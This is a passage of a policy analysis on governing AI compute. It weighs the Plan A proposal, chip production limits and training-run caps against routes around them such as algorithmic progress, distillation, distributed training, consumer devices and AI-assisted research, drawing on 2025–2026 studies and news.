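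He also points out that the Trump administration imposed several similar rules in January 2026, as part of its decision to sell certain chips to China. The rules, which few people noticed, require chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security and to send chips to an independent laboratory for testing. But they govern sales to a rival country, whereas Plan A would also apply to every large data centre at home.

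Another reply is that AI chips are too similar to consumer chips for the rules to cover only AI chips. For now, no ordinary laptop contains anything like an H100, which Alexander says costs $40,000. But the group thinks governments might have to cap the output of consumer devices, or require designs that can't train AI, if output seemed likely to reach about twice today's level, in case someone pooled enough of them. At current growth rates, output would reach that level in the mid-2030s. The comparison with medicines fails here, because combining enough aspirin doesn't produce Xanax. The computer export limits of the 1990s also began with supercomputers and eventually covered a Macintosh.

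The more serious complaint in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is that governments would be technically able to read nearly everything people ask an AI, because inspectors would tap the connections in data centres that serve customers. The plan would let companies run some models without keeping any record of conversations, but only on 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. A weaker privacy guarantee would cover another 100 million, and up to 100 billion would have none. The weaker guarantee alone could cover more than all the AI compute in the world today, so these limits would not affect many people at first, but they would become much tighter as the world's total grew. It would also be illegal after 2030 to train new open-weight models, which people could otherwise download and run privately.

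Kokotajlo's group answered that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, where fewer companies and countries would control the best AI. It added that Plan A would still work tolerably well without the ban on open-weight models and with much more private use. That is a concession, but the critic's point was that governments could adopt the monitoring and drop the privacy rules. Alexander similarly fears that a less idealistic government might ban open weights and never require companies to publish their algorithms. The privacy guarantee is weak because the two governments could revoke it, though they could also build such a monitoring system without Plan A.

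### Calls for a slower pace in autumn 2026

In the scenario, Plan A stays outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, predicted that most people would never read the plan and would reduce it to a few points. The first points on his list were slowing AI down and making a deal with China, and the last was that everything would still happen very fast.

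A much milder version of the idea reached Washington that autumn. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing, and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This addresses the same danger as Plan A, the loop in which AI improves AI, but would slow it by months instead of a decade. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

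In September, Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He had softened by early November, when Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A joint agreement is meant to address his concern about falling behind China, but he did not propose one.

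China showed no more interest in a common limit. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising some outside testing and shared warnings about serious incidents but setting no common limits on risk. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that neither China nor the United States signed. China may also see less need for a deal than the scenario assumes. The critic of Plan A's decision-making estimates the American lead in AI models at about eight months and doubts that a rising, confident power would accept such an invasive agreement to avoid falling behind.

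Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI and prepare ways to verify compliance. That work could begin before either government agreed to a limit.

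## Better algorithms and other routes that a chip limit leaves open

Sceptics have long objected that limiting hardware leaves other routes to AGI open. The most important one today is better software, which every developer already uses and is improving quickly. Others are training spread over many sites, pooled phones and laptops, new kinds of chips, AI-assisted chip design, and AI that doesn't use deep learning (the training of large neural networks). A route defeats a chip limit only if it is about as fast as the one the limit closes, and a slower route just shortens the delay.

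### How fast software improves

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute developers need each year to train a model of the same ability. The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compares 231 models by date, size and how well they predict text. It finds that the compute needed falls nearly threefold a year, halving about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months.

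At threefold a year, a fixed cap on training runs weakens quickly. Suppose governments set it at 10²⁴ operations, as in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. The time before a permitted run could match what 10²⁶ operations achieved at the start is

log(10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Matching GPT-6 Astra, which took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, would take 6.2 years. To keep the cap equally strict, governments would have to lower it by two thirds every year.

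Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several from 2025, with central values from 3× to 20× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets the 60× figure by weighting its results by judgement, and their median is about 16×. Epoch AI's own best guess is 10×, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×, though the author says this guess could easily change from day to day. At 10× a year, the cap in the example would lose its hundredfold margin in two years, and at 60× in a little over one.

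The range is so wide because developers rarely say how much compute they used, so each estimate rests on few models. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Comparing only those two models would imply a 240 million-fold improvement a year. The estimates also tend to assume that all companies have equally good software at any one time. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the 2024 study, argues that this assumption could make its rate up to nine times too fast. A simpler method compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released five years later. The two took about the same compute to train, but the newer one does much better on a standard test of knowledge, which suggests progress of 2× to 5× a year.

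"Algorithmic" may also be the wrong word for much of this progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's published training methods with each year's public collections of text. In training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. A regulator who monitored only new algorithms would miss most of these gains.

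### Catching up and moving ahead

Some of the fastest gains come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. If researchers count only the compute used to train the small model, this looks like a thirtyfold improvement in software. But distillation alone cannot make the small model more capable than the larger one.

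So a cap would probably weaken in two stages. First, people could still use the large models from before the cap, and developers could use these to train small models that perform nearly as well. That could take less than the 4.2 years in the example. The second stage, going beyond the old models, would be slower because developers would have no better model to copy.

*Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a 2026 study, supports this distinction. It finds that advances by the leading models came mainly from compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements that all developers shared raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the shared improvements account for about a fifth of the combined growth. Better techniques had their largest effects in models below the frontier. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach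 the same ability, so a good deal of progress may stay inside the companies that make it.

A committee should therefore worry about the fast estimates if it mainly fears that more people will gain access to the capabilities existing models already have. The slower estimates are probably a better guide if it fears AI more capable than any that exists.

### What OpenAI's data show

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of each of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

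Loss also falls when a company trains with more compute, so this does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then applied two years of research and a lot of unused compute at about the same time. The data fit this explanation fairly well. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's loss was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, but Mowshowitz doubts this. If gw is right, OpenAI's year is a small example of what a hardware overhang can do.

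Loss also doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and get rewards for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Pachocki wants AI companies to adopt common limits based partly on loss. A company would reach a loss limit sooner if its pretraining became more efficient, so such a limit would avoid the main weakness of a compute cap. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), is interested in shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one. Companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning, or look for better ways of training while they wait. A regulator would also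 depend on the companies to measure loss honestly and on comparable text, whereas it can count chips for itself.

### Would software keep improving without more chips?

The 4.2-year calculation assumes that software would keep improving at the same rate under a cap. The best evidence against this assumption is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), a study of which inventions had made training more efficient.

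Researchers removed improvements from a small modern model, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed without each. Most of the improvements made little difference. Together, all those tested, including the model's basic design, made it 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor from before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The older design, the LSTM, fell further behind the newer one, the Transformer, as compute increased. Epoch AI reads the gap as 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. By extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training became about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023:

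- the switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352;
- a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from contributed 3.7;
- everything else contributed 2.6.

The Transformer and the better balance help more at larger scales, and together they account for 88% of the gain, measured logarithmically. At very small scales, the total gain since 2012 was less than a hundredfold. In runs of 10¹⁶ operations it may have been only twentyfold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would have brought in ten years.

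On this account, much of the apparent progress in algorithms came from a few old ones that yielded larger gains as companies bought more chips. If training runs stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop too. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially.

Other results fit this pattern. The gains at very small scales are about 1.5× a year. In Patel and Han's runs of 10¹⁹ operations, the gains from data and models come to 1.9× a year if they multiply, and Gundlach's extrapolation to 10²² operations gives 2.1×. These figures cover different years and use different methods, so their steady rise with scale may be partly luck.

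There are good reasons for caution, though. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while leading models have many billions. The results for 2023 depend on extrapolating the LSTM's curve by about five orders of magnitude. The 2024 study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, reported that the same effect was negligible in data on published models. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data seems to explain more easily.

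People with few chips could still benefit from today's best methods, because the scales that count as small in these experiments are tiny. Sixteen H100s, the number the draft treaty would let people keep outside monitored facilities, could perform 1.3 × 10²² operations in about 24 days. At that scale, the Transformer already has nearly all the advantage that Gundlach and colleagues describe. A chip limit would do more to slow future improvements than to keep people from using past ones.

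### Finding new algorithms takes chips too

Researchers also need compute to discover which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas become useful only at larger scale. Training a model to reason, for example, would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2 but became very valuable with larger models. A laboratory that could run only small experiments would pursue some bad ideas and abandon some good ones.

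*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if its developer has enough training compute to exploit it. In that case, even a large improvement in algorithms wouldn't help until the developer had more chips. Real software is unlikely to depend that heavily on scale, since distillation and better data also help small models.

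How much all this matters can be seen by freezing the size of the largest training runs, which Epoch AI finds have grown 5× a year. Suppose some level of AI is two years away at the current pace. If software improves by a factor of s a year before the freeze and f a year after it,

years needed after the freeze = 2 × log(5 × s) ÷ log f

| Software progress before the freeze | Software progress after it | Years needed instead of two |
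| --- | --- | --- |
| 3× a year | 3× a year | 4.9 |
| 3× a year | 1.5× a year | 13 |
| 10× a year | 10× a year | 3.4 |
| 10× a year | 3× a year | 7.1 |

The freeze gains one to three years if software progress is unaffected, and five to eleven if it slows as much as Gundlach's results suggest it could. A quota on new chips would gain less time at first, because leading companies could keep enlarging their training runs by taking over chips from other users.

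The date of a freeze may matter as much as its strictness. One forecasting model of AI research assumes that ten times as much compute for experiments makes research about 2.5 times as productive. In that model, stopping the growth of compute at the start of 2027 postpones fully automated coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping the growth at the start of 2029 postpones automated coding by only about a year, because developers already have most of the chips they need by then. The exact dates are unreliable, but a committee that spent two years negotiating could plausibly lose most of that delay.

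### AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips

The delays in the table would be much shorter if AI systems took over the research and set off an intelligence explosion on the chips that already exist. Whether each improvement would speed up the next, or progress would peter out, depends on a ratio that economists of AI call r:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

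If r is above 1, progress accelerates even with no new chips. If it is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last. Published estimates are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1.

A rough calculation shows why. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites growth of about 140% a year in the staff of AI laboratories. If software efficiency triples each year, r is log 3 ÷ log 2.4, or about 1.25. If it grows tenfold, r is about 2.6. (Both figures are too high to the extent that extra compute for experiments, and not just extra staff, produced the gains.)

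Epoch AI argues that scale-dependent algorithms make past values of r misleading, because the efficiency gains came partly from larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees but thinks the error is small. He guesses that companies compare new methods with the previous year's, and training runs don't grow enormously in a year.

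In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, a gain of 3.3×, but part of that gain comes from the larger training run. With the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ operations, the new methods match what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

On a logarithmic scale, this correction reduces r by about a quarter. If software improves threefold a year, that would lower r from 1.25 to 0.95, enough to make progress slow down instead of accelerate. If software improves tenfold a year, r would fall from 2.6 to about 2, and progress would still accelerate. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real numbers, which would be more useful than further argument.

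Direct evidence is limited. In July, METR (2026) cited AI researchers' own reports of how much AI had raised their productivity. Researchers at Anthropic reported being about four times as productive, and those in a METR survey about twice as productive, but METR noted that both sources advised great caution. METR later found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. That evidence is firmer, but Anthropic was adding chips during that time, so it shows that AI can speed up research while compute is growing, but not what would happen if that growth stopped.

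An Epoch AI author expects a shortage of compute to prevent runaway progress in AI software, but still gives about a 15% chance that the software improves something like 100,000-fold within a year. Even on this fairly sceptical view, a committee that only counted chips would be taking a large risk. It would also have to control how existing chips were used, preferably starting before AI could do the software research.

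### Training in many places

Developers can also divide a training run among many small sites. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute counts this among the main ways that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about indefinite pauses.) If sites each small enough to escape monitoring can together train a dangerous model, a rule that covers only large data centres no longer works.

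Decentralised training is still far behind. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest decentralised run reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used proper AI chips. With software improving threefold a year, making up a thousandfold difference takes a little over six years.

Decentralised training does not yet threaten a cap near today's frontier, but it could already threaten a very low one. The draft treaty, for example, would allow no one more than 10²⁴ operations, which is almost exactly 0.1% of GPT-6 Astra's training run. Leading AI companies and smaller groups also keep publishing better methods, and Barnett thinks the resulting loss of control would be difficult to reverse.

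A limit on chip production still works when a run is spread out, because spreading it out adds no compute and the limit applies to chips wherever they are. But spreading out runs does weaken rules about how owners use chips. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller groups of chips, but they would then have to inspect many more owners.

### Phones and laptops

A production limit on AI chips would not cover the processors in ordinary devices, which together have a lot of computing power. *AI 2040* estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. That means hundreds of millions of devices, each with little memory and a slow connection to the others. Scott Alexander points out that even the Chinese government could not enlist that many in secret.

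The scenario proposes cap-and-trade, which some governments use for pollution, in case factories start making far more of these devices. Regulators would cap the number of AI-capable consumer chips and let manufacturers trade permits, but would not limit chips redesigned so that they can't train AI. Buyers would not need a licence, but they would pay more for a device with an unmodified chip. This seems workable, because there are few factories and nobody would have to inspect people's phones.

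But the 5–10% figure assumes today's software. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, a model as capable as today's best would take only 0.2–0.4% of the world's devices after three years, and about 0.01% after six. This matters less in *AI 2040*, because the legal limit rises and everyone else moves ahead. A committee that held the limit fixed would have to regulate consumer chips much sooner, or accept that a large criminal network or a government might eventually pool enough chips.

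### New chips and AI-assisted design

A new way of making chips without enormous fabs would remove the chokepoints that compute governance relies on. Peter Barnett calls this speculative and unlikely in the near term, since new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature. China's long effort to build its own EUV machine supports his view, since inventing an alternative should take longer than copying a known machine.

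Less radical changes would be enough to get around a badly written rule. Chips that compute with light, for example, don't need the finest transistors, so a limit on EUV machines or transistor density might not affect them. Regulators could deal with this by defining an AI chip by what it can do, as American export controls mostly have since 1991. They would still have to find the factories making these chips, and there are many more old factories than leading-edge ones.

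Google has used AI for several years to help lay out its own AI chips. It is much less clear how much AI speeds up chip design as a whole, but better designs could improve chips a lot even if transistors stopped shrinking. In Moore's breakdown of progress up to 1975, cleverer use of the silicon contributed more than either larger chips or finer lines.

The finished designs still need the same factories and high-bandwidth memory, so a production quota would apply to them. Its effect would depend heavily on the unit it used. If the quota allowed a fixed area of silicon each year and AI improved the performance of each square millimetre by 20% a year, the permitted output would perform about six times as much computation after ten years. If the quota limited total performance instead, better designs would lower costs but would not raise the total.

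AI might also help engineers improve the machines that make chips, which would eventually weaken the chokepoints. This is probably slower than improving software, because people have to build and test the machines, and a new fab takes years.

### AI without deep learning

The hardest route to assess is a new kind of AI that needs far less compute than deep learning. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to make an AI superhuman on modest hardware. If so, limits on large data centres would not be enough.

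The human brain is evidence that this is possible. By a common but very uncertain estimate, it does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly as many as one H100. Over thirty years, that adds up to about 10²⁴ operations, which is the draft treaty's cap. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore reach adult intelligence within the limit. But people start with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and nobody knows how much computing it would take to reproduce that.

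Over the past decade, however, the largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues identify, the Transformer, was most valuable to developers with the most compute. Companies also have strong reasons to look for cheaper methods, and they have spent the savings on more capable models. A new method might well follow the same pattern, in which case a chip limit would still hold back its most powerful uses.

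None of this gives a usable probability that an efficient new method will appear. One could appear next year or never, and regulators would have little warning. Once its inventors published it, governments would find it almost impossible to suppress.

### Which routes defeat a limit?

The answer depends on whether governments limit the production of chips or the size of training runs.

| Route | Against a limit on chip production | Against a fixed cap on training runs |
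| --- | --- | --- |
| Better software from human researchers | shortens the delay | shortens the delay, and defeats a permanent cap |
| Better software from AI researchers | could defeat it; too uncertain to call | could defeat it; too uncertain to call |
| Training over many sites | little effect | defeats a low cap unless inspectors also cover small sites |
| Phones and laptops | little effect for now | little effect for now, more as software improves |
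| New ways of making chips | would defeat it, but probably not for decades | shortens the delay by making compute cheaper |
| AI-assisted chip design | shortens the delay if the quota ignores performance | shortens the delay by making compute cheaper |
| AI without deep learning | too uncertain to call | too uncertain to call |

Of these routes, only ordinary software progress is certain to matter. Because of it, a fixed chip limit could not permanently prevent AGI unless AGI needs far more compute than anyone expects or governments also restrain research. A temporary limit could still be useful, because developers with fewer chips would have to wait for software improvements they would not otherwise need.
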